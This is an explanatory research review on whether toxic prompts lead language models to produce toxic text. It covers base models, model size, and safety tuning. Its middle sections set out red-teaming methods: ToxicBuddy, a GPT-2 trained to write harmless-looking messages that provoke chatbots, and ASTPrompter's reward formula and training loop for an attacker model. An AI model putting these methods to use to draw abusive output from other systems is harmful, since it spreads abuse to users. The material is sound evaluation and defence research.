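According to *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), DecodingTrust's toxic set consists of about 1,200 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. Gehman and colleagues had identified 1,225 prompts for which all five of their base models produced at least one output scoring 0.9 or more. Judging by their sizes and labels, the two sets are probably much the same. If so, the 98% shows that prompts that drew toxic outputs from the base models of 2020 still do so with newer ones. It is only weak evidence of how models respond to an average toxic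 prompt.

The study also examined a few outputs that scored 0.7 or more. The outputs usually had the same kind of toxicity as their prompts, with insults following insults and sexual language following sexual language. The severity of the outputs showed no consistent pattern. A prompt may therefore predict the type of abuse better than its severity, but a small sample chosen for its high scores can't confirm this.

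In May 2026, Surana and colleagues found a toxicity rate of 4.2% for single GPT-2 outputs, again using Perspective. They call the prompts non-toxic, but the prompts were taken from RealToxicityPrompts, which includes toxic ones, and the methods mention no step that removed those. The true rate for non-toxic prompts may therefore be below 4.2%. The study can't test the relation between prompt and output toxicity because it doesn't compare toxic with non-toxic prompts.

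### Why a base model mirrors its prompt

A base model is trained on documents in which one passage usually resembles the next, so the prompt is in effect evidence about the kind of document the model is continuing. A comment that opens with an insult tends to continue in the same tone, so an insult in the prompt makes further insults more likely.

An example with invented numbers shows how strong this evidence can be. Suppose 500 of 10,000 training documents are rants and the other 9,500 are calm, and that 40% of passages in the rants are toxic, compared with 1% in the calm documents. A swearword appears in the opening of 30% of the rants (150 documents) and 1% of the calm documents (95). An opening with a swearword therefore belongs to a rant 61% of the time, and an accurate model would continue it with a toxic passage about 25% of the time (0.61 × 40% + 0.39 × 1%). For an opening without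 a swearword, the figure is 2.4%. The swearword raises the risk about tenfold, but about three-quarters of the outputs that follow it are not toxic.

Copying explains part of the effect. *GLaM* notes that large models sometimes follow their prompts too closely, for instance by repeating phrases. But Gehman and colleagues ran GPT-2 with a filter that kept it from producing any word on a list of swearwords and slurs, and it still gave at least one toxic output for 81% of the toxic prompts, compared with 88% without the filter. So unless Perspective misclassified a great many of these outputs, the model was continuing the tone or subject of the prompts using words that weren't on the list.

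A model can only continue abuse in this way if it has learned what abuse looks like, so the training data matters too. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) added increasing amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, to a clean web corpus, and the toxicity of the resulting base models kept rising. Gehman and colleagues tried the reverse by training GPT-2 further on about 150,000 non-toxic documents. Toxicity probability fell from 48% to 23% for non-toxic prompts and from 88% to 59% for toxic ones, so toxic prompts were still far more likely to lead to a toxic output.

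Filtering the pretraining data may not prevent this either. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that filtering durably removed hazardous biological knowledge, and contrasted this with other work in which filtering did not durably prevent toxicity. One likely reason, though this is an inference, is that a toxic prompt supplies much of what the filter removed, since a single line is enough to show the model what rudeness looks like. A prompt that short could not supply the missing knowledge of virology.

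### Larger models follow the prompt more closely

Jain and colleagues used the Pythia family to isolate the effect of model size, since its models have different numbers of parameters but share the same training data. On English prompts, toxicity rose with size and then levelled off.

| Parameters | Average toxicity | Toxicity probability (10 outputs) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70 million | 0.21 | 38% |
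| 160 million | 0.25 | 43% |
| 410 million | 0.30 | 47% |
| 1 billion | 0.31 | 49% |
| 1.4 billion | 0.32 | 49% |
| 2.8 billion | 0.32 | 49% |
| 6.9 billion | 0.33 | 50% |
| 12 billion | 0.33 | 49% |

Size and output toxicity were almost unrelated across all the base models in the study, with a correlation of 0.015. Similarly, in the results from 2020, GPT-3 and the version of GPT-2 that Gehman and colleagues tested have nearly identical toxicity figures, although GPT-3 has about 1,500 times as many parameters. Size seems to affect toxicity within a model family, while differences in training data outweigh that effect between families.

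In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, an early Anthropic paper, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) tested plain language models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, on 500 toxic and 500 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. The average toxicity of the outputs rose steadily with model size for both groups of prompts.

In *Scaling Language Models* (2021), which tested DeepMind's Gopher family, the models' toxicity without a prompt was low and did not increase with size. With prompts, larger models matched the prompt's toxicity more closely, up to about 7 billion parameters. This suggests that size increases a model's response to the prompt rather than its underlying toxicity. The same effect may explain the rise that Askell and colleagues saw on non-toxic prompts. Over a third of the non-toxic prompts in the dataset are openings of toxic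 sentences, and a larger model should be better at picking up the hints in them, though none of these studies tested that directly.

A polite context reduces toxicity more in larger models, as expected if they are better at following context. When the Gopher team put the prompts into a conversation with an assistant instructed to be respectful and polite, toxicity no longer rose with model size. Askell and colleagues found that adding fourteen example conversations and a request for a non-toxic completion reduced toxicity after toxic prompts much more in large models than in small ones.

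### How much of the correlation is real?

Most of these studies scored prompts and outputs with the same classifier, so its errors, such as overrating the toxicity of text that mentions minorities, can inflate the correlation. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* found that terms for minority groups were often among the words that contributed most to its highest-scoring outputs. Some of those outputs were surely hateful, but others may have scored high because of Perspective's known bias.

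A better test would score the prompts with one tool and the outputs with an unrelated tool or human raters. Askell and colleagues came close by using prompts with Perspective labels and scoring the outputs with a different classifier. But that classifier was also trained on Jigsaw's data, and its scores for the prompts correlated with Perspective's at 0.83, so the two tools probably share many mistakes.

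The correlation of 0.65 also partly measures whether a model stays on the subject. When Jain and colleagues ran Llama Guard on their English prompts, it classified 7,823 of about 24,800 as sexual content and only 351 as violence and hate, so many of the more toxic prompts seem to be pornographic. A model that continues a pornographic text with more of the same will get a high toxicity score without insulting or threatening anyone.

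Then there is the even sampling across the scale. It gives the researchers enough toxic prompts to study, but it also makes the correlation larger than it would be in ordinary text, where nearly all prompts have low scores. When prompts hardly differ in toxicity, their differences can't explain much about the outputs. If u is the spread of prompt scores in ordinary text as a fraction of the spread in the test, and if the straight line and the scatter around it stay the same, the new correlation is

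r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

With r = 0.65 and a spread one third as wide, r′ is about 0.27, and the share of variance that the prompt's score accounts for falls from 42% to 8%. The one third is only an illustration, and the scatter may well be smaller among mild prompts, in which case the correlation would fall less. But ordinary text certainly contains far fewer toxic passages than these datasets. In the web text that Gehman and colleagues examined, 2.1% of documents scored 0.5 or more.

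Perspective's 501-character limit may have lowered the measured correlation, since a 400-token English prompt is roughly 1,600 characters long. If the limit applied when Jain and colleagues scored the prompts, a long prompt's score reflects only its opening, while the output continues from its end. A rant that begins calmly would then be scored as a mild prompt with a toxic output.

The sampling also distorts the comparison with human writers. In RealToxicityPrompts, the toxicity of the two halves of the original sentences has a correlation of −0.08, so people appear no more likely to write a toxic second half after a toxic first half. *GLaM* attributes this to how the sentences were selected and to the toxic part tending to come late. If a sentence is in the dataset because it contains one slur, the half without the slur is probably clean. Choosing sentences by their total score therefore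 creates a negative relation that ordinary writing may not have, and the contrast between models and people is much less striking than it looks.

Despite these problems, the direction of the effect is in little doubt, because it appears in many models and the way they are trained readily explains it. The figure of 0.65 is much less certain. It comes from web text with a lot of added toxicity, and there is no good reason to expect the same number for the questions and requests people type into a chatbot.

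### Average toxicity and the most toxic output

A correlation describes what happens on average, whereas a worst-case test measures the highest score. *GLaM* reports that even after prompts with low toxicity, a batch of 25 continuations very likely contained at least one that most readers would find toxic. The more outputs a tester draws, the less the prompt's score matters for the maximum. In 2020, GPT-2 had an 88% chance of producing at least one toxic output in 25 after toxic prompts, and a 48% chance after non-toxic ones. If every prompt within a group carried the same risk, drawing 100 outputs would raise these chances to almost 100% and 93%. Real prompts vary in risk, so the second figure would be lower, but the gap should still narrow.

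Askell and colleagues found that the scores also fall into two clusters, a large one near the bottom of the scale and a smaller one near the top. As their models grew, more outputs fell in the upper cluster. The average score rose smoothly, while expected maximum toxicity and toxicity probability changed much less regularly. Prompt toxicity probably works in a similar way, making toxic outputs more frequent rather than making every output slightly more toxic. This is also an inference, and it would explain why a prompt can predict the average well but the extreme poorly.

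If toxic prompts are rare, a filter that catches all of them would still let through most of the prompts that can lead to toxic outputs. Suppose that 2% of 10,000 prompts are toxic, about the share in ordinary web text, and that a model behaves as GPT-2 did with 25 outputs per prompt. Of the 200 toxic prompts, 176 would produce at least one toxic output. So would about 4,700 (48%) of the 9,800 non-toxic prompts, which would make up 96% of all the prompts that did. The 48% rate is probably too high for ordinary text, but even at a tenth of that rate, non-toxic prompts would make up 73%. Their share of the toxic outputs themselves would be smaller, because each toxic prompt would tend to produce more of them.

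## Can prompts that look harmless make these models produce toxic text?

They can. In one early test, 62% of a chatbot's toxic replies followed messages that a classifier scored as harmless. Writing such prompts on purpose is harder. ASTPrompter, an attacker trained against base models, relies heavily on toxic attack text. In an experiment that removed the reward for toxic attack text, it did little better than no attack.

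### Forum posts sent to early chatbots

In *Why So Toxic?*, Si, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2022) sent forum posts to two chatbots as if a user had typed them. They sampled a million posts each from 4chan's politics board and Reddit, and kept those of 5 to 20 words. Both chatbots were first trained on Reddit text. BlenderBot-small, with 90 million parameters, was then trained on friendly conversations, and TwitterBot, with over 700 million, on tweets. Both are tiny by today's standards.

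Perspective scored every post and every reply, with 0.5 as the threshold for toxicity. The team published each combination of toxic or non-toxic post and reply as a share of all pairs. The rates below come from those shares.

| Posts | Chatbot | Toxic posts that drew a toxic reply | Non-toxic posts that drew a toxic reply | Share of toxic replies that followed non-toxic posts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
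| 4chan politics | BlenderBot-small | 11.3% | 7.3% | 62% |
| 4chan politics | TwitterBot | 15.3% | 3.7% | 38% |
| Reddit politics | BlenderBot-small | 6.5% | 1.2% | 48% |
| Reddit politics | TwitterBot | 13.1% | 1.7% | 41% |

Toxic posts were always more likely than non-toxic ones to get toxic replies, which fits the average correlation found in base models. But non-toxic posts still led to a large share of the toxic replies, because they outnumbered toxic posts by about 2.5 to 1 on 4chan and 5 to 1 in the Reddit politics forum. In the three other Reddit forums, non-toxic posts led to between 38% and 47% of the toxic replies.

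The rates are low partly because both chatbots used beam search, which looks for a highly probable reply as a whole and normally returns the same one each time. The table therefore counts only the posts for which that reply was toxic. With enough tries, random sampling would probably have produced toxic replies to many more posts.

The 62% is a rough figure because the classifier makes errors. Three of the researchers labelled 950 posts and replies by hand and compared their majority vote with Perspective. Only 53% of the texts that Perspective flagged were toxic in their judgment, and it missed 36% of those they considered toxic. So some of the "toxic replies" were mild, such as one telling the user that something made them look silly. Some of the "non-toxic posts" were surely hostile, since posts on a board like this often score below 0.5 only because the writer avoided swearwords. One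 low-scoring post that Si and colleagues print, for example, assumes that the reader hates Israel.

### Political topics and questions

The team looked for common features in the non-toxic 4chan posts that drew toxic replies from BlenderBot-small. The most frequent words in these posts concerned race, gender and politics, and many of the posts were questions. Some were entirely generic. One question about what a conversation had been about scored 0.05 for toxicity, and the chatbot replied by calling the user a bad person. The team suggests that when a generic question contains a rare word, the model has little information to base a reply on and produces nearly random text.

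These counts are weaker evidence than they look. A politics board is full of political questions, so they would also be common among the posts that drew harmless replies. Finding out whether questions are riskier requires comparing the two groups rather than counting words in only one.

Si and colleagues also sorted the successful posts, which scored below 0.5 but drew replies scoring 0.5 or higher, into 100 clusters by meaning. The clusters with the mildest posts tended to have the most toxic replies. Because every post in this set drew a toxic reply, the pattern shows only how toxic those replies were, not how often mild posts draw them. The rates in the table show that rude posts draw toxic replies more often than mild ones.

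A better test is to write new messages of the same kind and try them. The team trained GPT-2 on the non-toxic posts that had drawn toxic replies, creating a system called ToxicBuddy, and had it generate 3,000 messages. Against TwitterBot, 23.5% of the exchanges consisted of a non-toxic message and a toxic reply, compared with 2.7% for the original 4chan posts. Against BlenderBot-small, the same procedure lowered the rate from 5.2% to 2.7%.

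Results for sentence forms were also mixed. When the team made each message begin with one of 30 three-word openings that were common among the successful posts, TwitterBot's figure rose to 32.6%. With two-word openings, it fell to 19.6%. Only 8 of the 30 three-word openings drew any toxic replies, though most of those 8 began questions. The exact wording clearly matters, so a rule that treats all questions as dangerous would be too simple.

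ToxicBuddy's messages also worked on three chatbots that were not used in its training. The share of non-toxic messages with toxic replies was 3.3% for BlenderBot-medium, 6.7% for BlenderBot-large and 8.3% for DialoGPT, a chatbot trained on Reddit. The share was 1% or less for messages that people had written to be offensive, but most of those messages scored as toxic and so could not count, whatever the reply. The average toxicity of the replies is a fairer way to compare the two sets of messages.

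| Messages | BlenderBot-medium | BlenderBot-large | DialoGPT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ToxicBuddy | 0.142 | 0.180 | 0.182 |
| Deliberately offensive | 0.135 | 0.182 | 0.169 |
| Polite conversation | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.075 |

By this measure, the harmless-looking prompts were about as effective at making the models produce toxic text as the offensive ones, even though their own toxicity averaged 0.22, compared with 0.67 for the offensive prompts.

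The team also gave the three chatbots half-sentences from RealToxicityPrompts. Toxic prompts drew toxic replies 1.1% to 5.3% of the time, and non-toxic prompts did so at most 0.23% of the time. GPT-2 had done far worse on that dataset, but it had 25 tries at each prompt, whereas each chatbot gave a single reply. The format probably matters as well, because a base model has to finish an abusive sentence, while a chatbot can respond to it. A prompt set built for one kind of model can therefore make the other look safe.

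### How ASTPrompter searches

Forum posts show what a base model produces by accident, but finding its worst output requires a search. Automated searches often produce gibberish prompts that nobody would type. To avoid this, Hardy and colleagues based ASTPrompter on adaptive stress testing, a method from aviation and self-driving cars that looks for failures that are likely to occur.

Likelihood here means likelihood according to the target, and the usual measure of it is perplexity. For a passage a of n tokens that follows a conversation s, it is

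perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(aᵢ | s, a₁ … aᵢ₋₁) )

where p is the probability that the target assigns to each token. If the target gave every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens at each step. Fluent, predictable text has a low perplexity and gibberish a very high one.

Training goes as follows:

1. Take the opening of a Reddit conversation that scores below 0.5 for toxicity.
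2. Have the attacker write two alternative passages that continue it.
3. Have the target, whose weights never change, continue each of them.
4. Give each version a reward, and mark the attacker's passage with the higher reward as the better one.
5. Continue both versions in the same way, to a depth of three turns. This gives 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 pairs of passages.
6. Adjust the attacker to favour the better passage in each pair, then start again with the improved attacker.

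The reward is

R = α·U(r) + ζ·U(a, r) + γ·(1/n) log p(a | s)

Here r is the target's reply, U is a classifier's score from 0 to 1, and α, ζ and γ are weights. The first term rewards an unsafe reply. The second scores the attacker's passage and the reply together, to catch cases where two harmless passages are offensive in combination. It also rewards the attacker for writing offensive text itself, which matters a great deal. The third term is minus the logarithm of the perplexity, so it penalises text to which the target assigns low probability. Raising the perplexity from 20 to 50 lowers the attacker's reward by about 0.9γ.

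Step 6 uses a method called identity preference optimisation. Let h be the amount by which the attacker has come to favour the better passage a⁺ over the worse one a⁻, compared with the untrained attacker π₀:

h = log [π(a⁺)/π(a⁻)] − log [π₀(a⁺)/π₀(a⁻)]

Training minimises (h − 1/(2β))². This loss is lowest when h equals a fixed margin, 1/(2β), so training does not keep strengthening the attacker's preferences beyond that point, which helps the attacker keep writing normal English. Hardy and colleagues set β to 0.01, which gives a margin of 50.

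Unsafe replies are so rare at first that the attacker would have little to learn from. The team therefore builds half of the training pairs from RealToxicityPrompts. To make each pair, it cuts a prompt at a random point and treats the real continuation as better than the attacker's own.

### Results on Llama 3.1 8B

The trained attacker got unsafe replies 39.0% of the time, compared with 2.6% for an untrained one, which is effectively no attack. An attacker trained only to imitate RealToxicityPrompts got them 7.4% of the time, so most of the gain came from training on the target's responses.

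Hostile prompts written by people reached only 3.0%, barely more than no attack. They came from Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, a collection of conversations in which people tried to provoke chatbots into offensive replies. This result is consistent with the finding that toxic prompts lead to toxic outputs, because hostile intentions don't always produce toxic wording. For example, a question that might trick a chatbot into agreeing with a bigot gives a base model little abusive language to continue. The messages that Si and colleagues drew from the same collection had an average toxicity of 0.42, below the usual threshold. In an earlier version of the ASTPrompter experiments, with GPT-2 as the target, only 11.5% of the turns with prompts from the collection counted as toxic, even when the classifier scored prompt and reply together.

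A fixed list of prompts can underestimate a model's worst-case unsafe rate. A tester with only these hostile prompts would have put Llama's rate at 3%, but the trained attacker reached 39.0%, which is itself only a lower bound on the worst case.

These Llama figures are not toxicity rates, because Llama Guard's "unsafe" label also covers other harms. The attacker often steered conversations towards politics, sex or profanity, and sexual violence was a common theme. But the target's unsafe replies often contained no slurs or swearing. In one published example, an exchange about religion ends with the target linking Muslims to terrorism in calm, grammatical sentences. Most readers would call that hateful, but a classifier that relies on rude words could easily miss it.

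### How toxic was the attack text?

The earlier GPT-2 experiments used Detoxify, so their results do concern toxicity. They also include tests that each removed one term of the reward. The perplexities below are converted from average logarithms, and each row comes from a single training run.

| Attacker's reward | Toxic replies | Toxic when attack and reply are scored together | Typical perplexity of attack text |
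| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three terms | 33.3% | 85.9% | 22 |
| No term for the reply alone | 29.1% | 83.8% | 18 |
| No term for attack and reply together | 4.5% | 9.0% | 16 |
| No term for likelihood | 74.9% | 93.4% | 53 |
| Untrained attacker | 2.7% | 4.1% | 22 |

With the full reward, the attack and reply together were toxic in 86% of turns, but the reply alone was toxic in only 33%. In at least half of the turns, the toxicity therefore came from the attack text or the combination. Hardy and colleagues acknowledge that their attackers generally use toxic text to provoke toxic replies, and they leave attacks with non-toxic text to future work. So although the conversation begins with a harmless Reddit comment, the prompt the target finally sees is usually not harmless.

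Removing the reward for toxic replies made little difference. An attacker that learned to make the whole exchange toxic got toxic replies nearly as often, as one would expect if the target simply mirrors the toxicity of its prompt. Removing the reward for making the whole exchange toxic cut toxic replies to 4.5%, not far above the untrained attacker's 2.7%. The team thinks toxic replies to mild text were too rare for the attacker to learn what caused them. If so, effective mild prompts may still exist despite the failed search. ToxicBuddy had a better start because it learned from thousands of mild posts that had already drawn toxic replies.

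The reward in the Llama experiments still included the second term, so the attacker's text there was probably often unsafe too. The calmer examples suggest it may have been less crude, though.

Without the likelihood term, the GPT-2 attacker more than doubled its success rate, but its text soon degenerated into lists of sexual terms and curses. In the version published in November 2025, Hardy and colleagues report that changing a single setting moves the attacker along the trade-off between success and perplexity. A success rate for such an attacker therefore means little unless the tester also reports how natural its text was.

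Low perplexity means that each word is plausible given the words before it, but such passages may still be rare. The untrained GPT-2 attacker wrote text with the same typical perplexity as the trained one, but the target's replies to it were toxic only 2.7% of the time. Since that attacker was a copy of the target, 2.7% is roughly how often the target would produce toxic text on its own. The trained attacker finds plausible passages that the target would seldom write. These passages are also not especially plausible as messages from people, whose hostile prompts had a typical perplexity of 85.

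### The attacker matters more than the target

Hardy and colleagues found that the attack also works on Mistral-7B, Qwen-7B and TinyLlama, with or without access to the target's probabilities. In their comparison across models, the attack's success varied far more with the choice of attacker than with the choice of target.

The GPT-2 experiments show a milder version of the same pattern. Replacing the small GPT-2 attacker with the larger GPT-2 XL cut toxic replies from 33% to 19% when the target was GPT-2, and from 44% to 26% when it was GPT-2 XL. Changing the target shifted the rate by only 7 to 10 percentage points. The larger attacker wrote much more fluent text, and the drop in toxic replies seems to be a tradeoff for that fluency.

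Base models learn from similar web text, which may be why an attack on one tends to work on others. This also means a single success rate reflects the attacker as much as the target. To compare two targets, a tester has to run the same attackers on both. Even then, the exact levels are uncertain. For Llama attacking Llama, Hardy and colleagues report an average unsafe score of 0.425 in their main results and 0.227 in their comparison across models.

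### Ordinary half-sentences and single words

Some harmless-looking prompts carry a high risk of toxic output, and finding them doesn't require an attacker. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (January 2026) ran each of the first 1,000 prompts in RealToxicityPrompts 100 times on the base models Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 1B. A separate classifier labelled each output as toxic or not. Most prompts never led to a toxic output, and OLMo's overall rate was 0.6%.

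A few innocuous fragments were far riskier than most, but often on only one of the two models. The fragment about a merry band produced 27 toxic outputs in 100 on Llama and 3 on OLMo. The reverse was true of the opening of a news item about a suspended teacher, which produced none on Llama and 24 on OLMo, and of a fragment about a little girl and her piglet, which produced 2 and 26. These gaps can't be due to chance, because a prompt with a true rate of 0.6% would almost never produce 20 toxic outputs in 100.

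The study lists 17 of these high-risk prompts, none of which contains a slur or a swearword. Together they led OLMo to produce 199 toxic outputs. If the 0.6% rate applies to all 100,000 of OLMo's outputs, about 600 were toxic, so fewer than 2% of the prompts led to about a third of the toxic outputs. A test that draws one output from each of a few hundred prompts could easily miss such concentrated risk.

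To find out which words were responsible, the researchers replaced one word at a time with a blank and ran the prompt another 100 times. They counted a word as an explanation if removing it brought the number of toxic outputs down to about 5 in 100 or fewer. If no single word was enough, they tried combinations. One word was usually enough, often an unremarkable one. For the merry-band fragment on Llama, blanking out the word "a" reduced the count from 27 to 0, and so did blanking out "of".

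Removing any of several words had the same effect, so the risk seems to depend on the whole phrase rather than on the word "a" alone. The blank itself may also have an effect, because text with a gap looks like a school exercise, and a base model might continue it as one.

The researchers then built new prompts for OLMo, each containing five words drawn at random. When the words came from the explanations, 3.0% of outputs were toxic, compared with 2.3% when they came from anywhere in the high-risk prompts. Both are well above 0.6%, but the small gap between them could be due to chance, because the risk varies so much from prompt to prompt. So the explanations help show why a particular prompt is risky, but there is little evidence yet that they identify words that are risky in general.

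### What a filter on prompt toxicity would miss

A filter that blocked every message scoring 0.5 or more would have stopped 28% of the 4chan posts. It would still have let through the posts that drew 62% of BlenderBot-small's toxic replies and 38% of TwitterBot's. Of the posts it blocked, 89% drew a non-toxic reply from BlenderBot-small and 85% did from TwitterBot. Lowering the threshold would catch more of the posts that draw toxic replies, but it would also block a lot of ordinary talk about race, religion and politics, whose toxicity Perspective already tends to overrate.

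Such a filter would do better against ASTPrompter, because so much of the attack text is toxic. A filter that looks for gibberish would not help much, because the attacker's training keeps its text fluent. Neither kind would flag a harmless-looking prompt such as half a sentence about a piglet. A blocklist of known high-risk prompts would help only with the model they were found on, as the differences between Llama and OLMo show.

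Si and colleagues tried a stronger filter, a safety classifier trained on messages that people had written to fool it. The filter cut ToxicBuddy's success rate from 6.7% to 0.8% on BlenderBot-large, but only from 8.3% to 2.9% on DialoGPT. It also left some users without a proper answer to a harmless message.

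## How much does safety tuning change the output, and does prompt toxicity still matter?

Safety tuning usually reduces a model's toxicity, but the reduction ranges from almost nothing to a hundredfold, depending on the model, the training data and the prompt. A prompt's toxicity still affects a tuned model's output, though less predictably, because the model may politely refuse the most hateful requests.

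### Llama and Gemma before and after tuning

The cleanest test compares a base model with its developer's own tuned version. Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, did this for two Llama models from Meta and two Gemma models from Google. They used 2,400 prompts: 1,000 drawn at random from RealToxicityPrompts, 1,000 from the same dataset with severe toxicity scores above 0.75, and 400 about race, gender, age or religion. Each model wrote one continuation of up to 50 tokens per prompt, with greedy decoding. The table gives the share of toxic outputs before and after tuning.

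| Model | All prompts | Severely toxic prompts | Random prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | 9.2% → 6.3% | 15.2% → 7.8% | 2.2% → 2.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8% → 4.1% | 14.0% → 7.2% | 2.1% → 1.0% |
| Gemma-2B | 5.0% → 1.1% | 8.7% → 1.5% | 1.3% → 0.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6% → 0.6% | 10.4% → 1.1% | 1.5% → 0.2% |

Tuning cut the overall rate by about a third for the older Llama and by about 90% for the newer Gemma. The rates are low partly because the team used a hate-speech classifier, which detects abuse aimed at a group and should miss many ordinary insults that Perspective would flag. Greedy decoding also misses outputs that appear only occasionally under sampling.

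Some groups of prompts showed no improvement. The older Llama's rate on prompts about gender rose from 7% to 15% after tuning, and the newer Llama's rate on prompts about religion rose from 4% to 9%. Each group had only 100 prompts, so these increases of eight and five outputs could be due to chance.

The team also ran a Bayesian comparison, which combines a loose starting assumption with the data to give a range of plausible values for a difference. They treated each model's scores as draws from a t-distribution (a bell curve with heavy tails) and estimated the difference between the centres of the two models' curves. For all four pairs, the plausible values corresponded to lower toxicity for the tuned model.

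This is better evidence about typical outputs than about the worst ones, because extreme values have little influence on the estimated centre of a heavy-tailed t-distribution. When over 90% of outputs are harmless, the toxic ones are the extreme values. The simple rates in the table are more useful for a worst-case estimate.

### Later training on harmless data

Hawkins and colleagues then trained the tuned models further on Dolly, a set of 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers with no deliberately toxic content. They made one pass through the data, using a low-compute method that adjusts only a small set of added weights. They included two Phi models from Microsoft, which has not released the base versions.

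| Model | Base | Tuned | Tuned, then trained on Dolly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma-2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | – | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | – | 3.9% | 6.4% |

In five of the six models, training on harmless data undid much or all of the apparent benefit of safety tuning. The team suggests that the models may have forgotten their safety tuning, in which case they should drift back towards their base rates of toxicity. Alternatively, they may have picked up the style of the new data, in which case they should all end up at a similar rate.

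The results fit the second explanation somewhat better. After tuning on Dolly, all six rates were between 5.8% and 8.8% and had little relation to the base rates. Gemma-2B had the lowest base rate of the four and ended with the highest rate, while Llama-2-7B did the reverse. Six small models and one dataset are too few to settle this, but a tester shouldn't assume that a tuned model with weakened safeguards behaves like its base model.

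Further training can raise or lower toxicity. On the severely toxic prompts, the original Llama 3.1 had a toxicity rate of 7.2%. A version that outside developers had adapted for Chinese had a rate of 10.2%, and a version adapted for German had a rate of 5.7%.

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports a similar rise in toxicity for GPT-4o-mini, a commercial OpenAI model. The researchers scored only replies that were not refusals. After training on Dolly, the model produced a threat to kill the reader for voting, which the original model did not do. A model can therefore refuse most harmful requests and still be very toxic when it answers.

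### Average toxicity across 62 models

Jain and colleagues found that the instruction-tuned and preference-tuned models they tested were less toxic than the base models, which had an average toxicity score of 0.281. The effect sizes were 0.40 and 0.43, where an effect size is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If the standard deviation were 0.25, for example, an effect size of 0.40 would mean a gap of 0.10 and a tuned average of about 0.18.

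That gap is modest. If both sets of scores followed bell curves, a random base-model output would be more toxic than a random tuned-model output about 61% of the time. The groups contain different models, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of tuning alone. Individual models differed far more, with toxicity scores ranging from 0.078 for a Llama 2 chat model to 0.328 for a Pythia base model.

The choice of preference method mattered little. Jain and colleagues compared models trained on the same data with different methods and found effect sizes below 0.1. They suspect that the data matters more than the method.

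### Preference training that changed almost nothing

*More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024) supports that suspicion. The researchers trained three Pythia models and Llama-7B on about 100,000 choices between replies from Bai and colleagues' public dataset. The models first learned to imitate the chosen replies, and then one of two preference methods trained them to favour chosen replies over rejected ones.

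The team measured expected maximum toxicity with five outputs per prompt. Toxicity rose slightly after the imitation step and fell slightly after the preference step, and the net change was mostly within the margin of error. This pattern held for toxic and non-toxic prompts, and for friendly and hostile instructions to the model.

The training data explains much of this. Perspective scored 5.7% of the chosen replies and 8.6% of the rejected ones as toxic. In the web text that Gehman and colleagues examined, 2.1% of documents were toxic, so the imitation step may have used text more toxic than ordinary web pages.

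The preference data also favored non-toxic replies only slightly. The rejected reply was toxic in 8.6% of pairs and the chosen reply in 5.7%, so pairs in which only the rejected reply was toxic outnumbered pairs in which only the chosen reply was toxic by just 2.9% of the dataset. Companies such as Meta and OpenAI have added private data with safety labels, which probably accounts for much of the difference between this result and the large drops in Gemma.

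The baseline also matters. In the main test, Li and colleagues told the untrained models to be helpful assistants and follow human morals. A polite context already lowers the toxicity of base models, so the training had less toxicity left to remove. But the training also had little effect when the instructions encouraged abuse, so the baseline can't fully explain the small effect.

Weak training is another possibility, since the learning rate in the imitation step was only a fiftieth as high for the two largest models as for the smallest. However, the same training clearly changed the models' behaviour, raising their agreement with stereotypes from under 40% to over 80%. A label such as "preference-tuned" is therefore a poor guide to how toxic a model will be.

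### How refusals weaken the link

A base model tends to match the tone of its prompt, but a tuned model can refuse. *TriEval* (2026), which tests models for bias, toxicity and truthfulness, asked four tuned models for abusive text, including a message telling someone they are worthless. All four refused. When asked for the "worthless" message, Llama 3 and Mistral politely suggested kinder ones, and their replies had a very low toxicity score of 0.05 despite the cruel prompt.

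Tuning does not always produce such refusals, although the study calls them a standard result. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that one version of Mistral's official tuned 7B model complied with about 70% of a set of clearly harmful requests, which covered more than toxicity.

A simple model shows what refusals do to the relation between prompt and output. Let b(p) be the chance that a base model gives a toxic output to prompt p, and let r(p) be the chance that the tuned model refuses. If refusals are never toxic and the tuned model otherwise answers just as the base model would, its chance of a toxic output is

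t(p) = (1 − r(p)) × b(p)

The numbers below are invented.

| Prompt | Base model toxic, b | Tuned model refuses, r | Tuned model toxic, t | b ÷ t |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mild | 2% | 0% | 2% | 1 |
| Rude | 30% | 20% | 24% | 1.25 |
| Hateful | 80% | 95% | 4% | 20 |

More toxic prompts are always riskier for the base model. With the tuned model, risk rises and then falls, so rude prompts are the most dangerous and hateful ones are nearly as safe as mild ones. Because this pattern is far from a straight line, the tuned model would show a weak correlation between prompt toxicity and risk, even though the prompt has a large effect.

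Jain and colleagues found that prompt and output toxicity were less closely linked among highly toxic prompts. Among prompts with low toxicity, the correlation was 0.43 for preference-tuned models and 0.32 for instruction-tuned ones. Among highly toxic prompts, it fell to 0.16 and 0.18, respectively, so differences in toxicity among those prompts account for only about 3% of the variation in output toxicity. Splitting the prompts into groups lowers any correlation, but that alone wouldn't explain why the correlation is so much lower among the highly toxic ones.

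Prompt toxicity still matters, especially when the prompt is an unfinished sentence rather than a request. In tests by Hawkins and colleagues, the tuned version of Llama 3.1 was about seven times as likely to give a toxic output to a severely toxic prompt as to a random one. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* also found far more toxicity after toxic prompts in its instruction-tuned models. An unfinished abusive sentence doesn't look much like a request, so it may not trigger a refusal.

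### ChatGPT and ordinary requests

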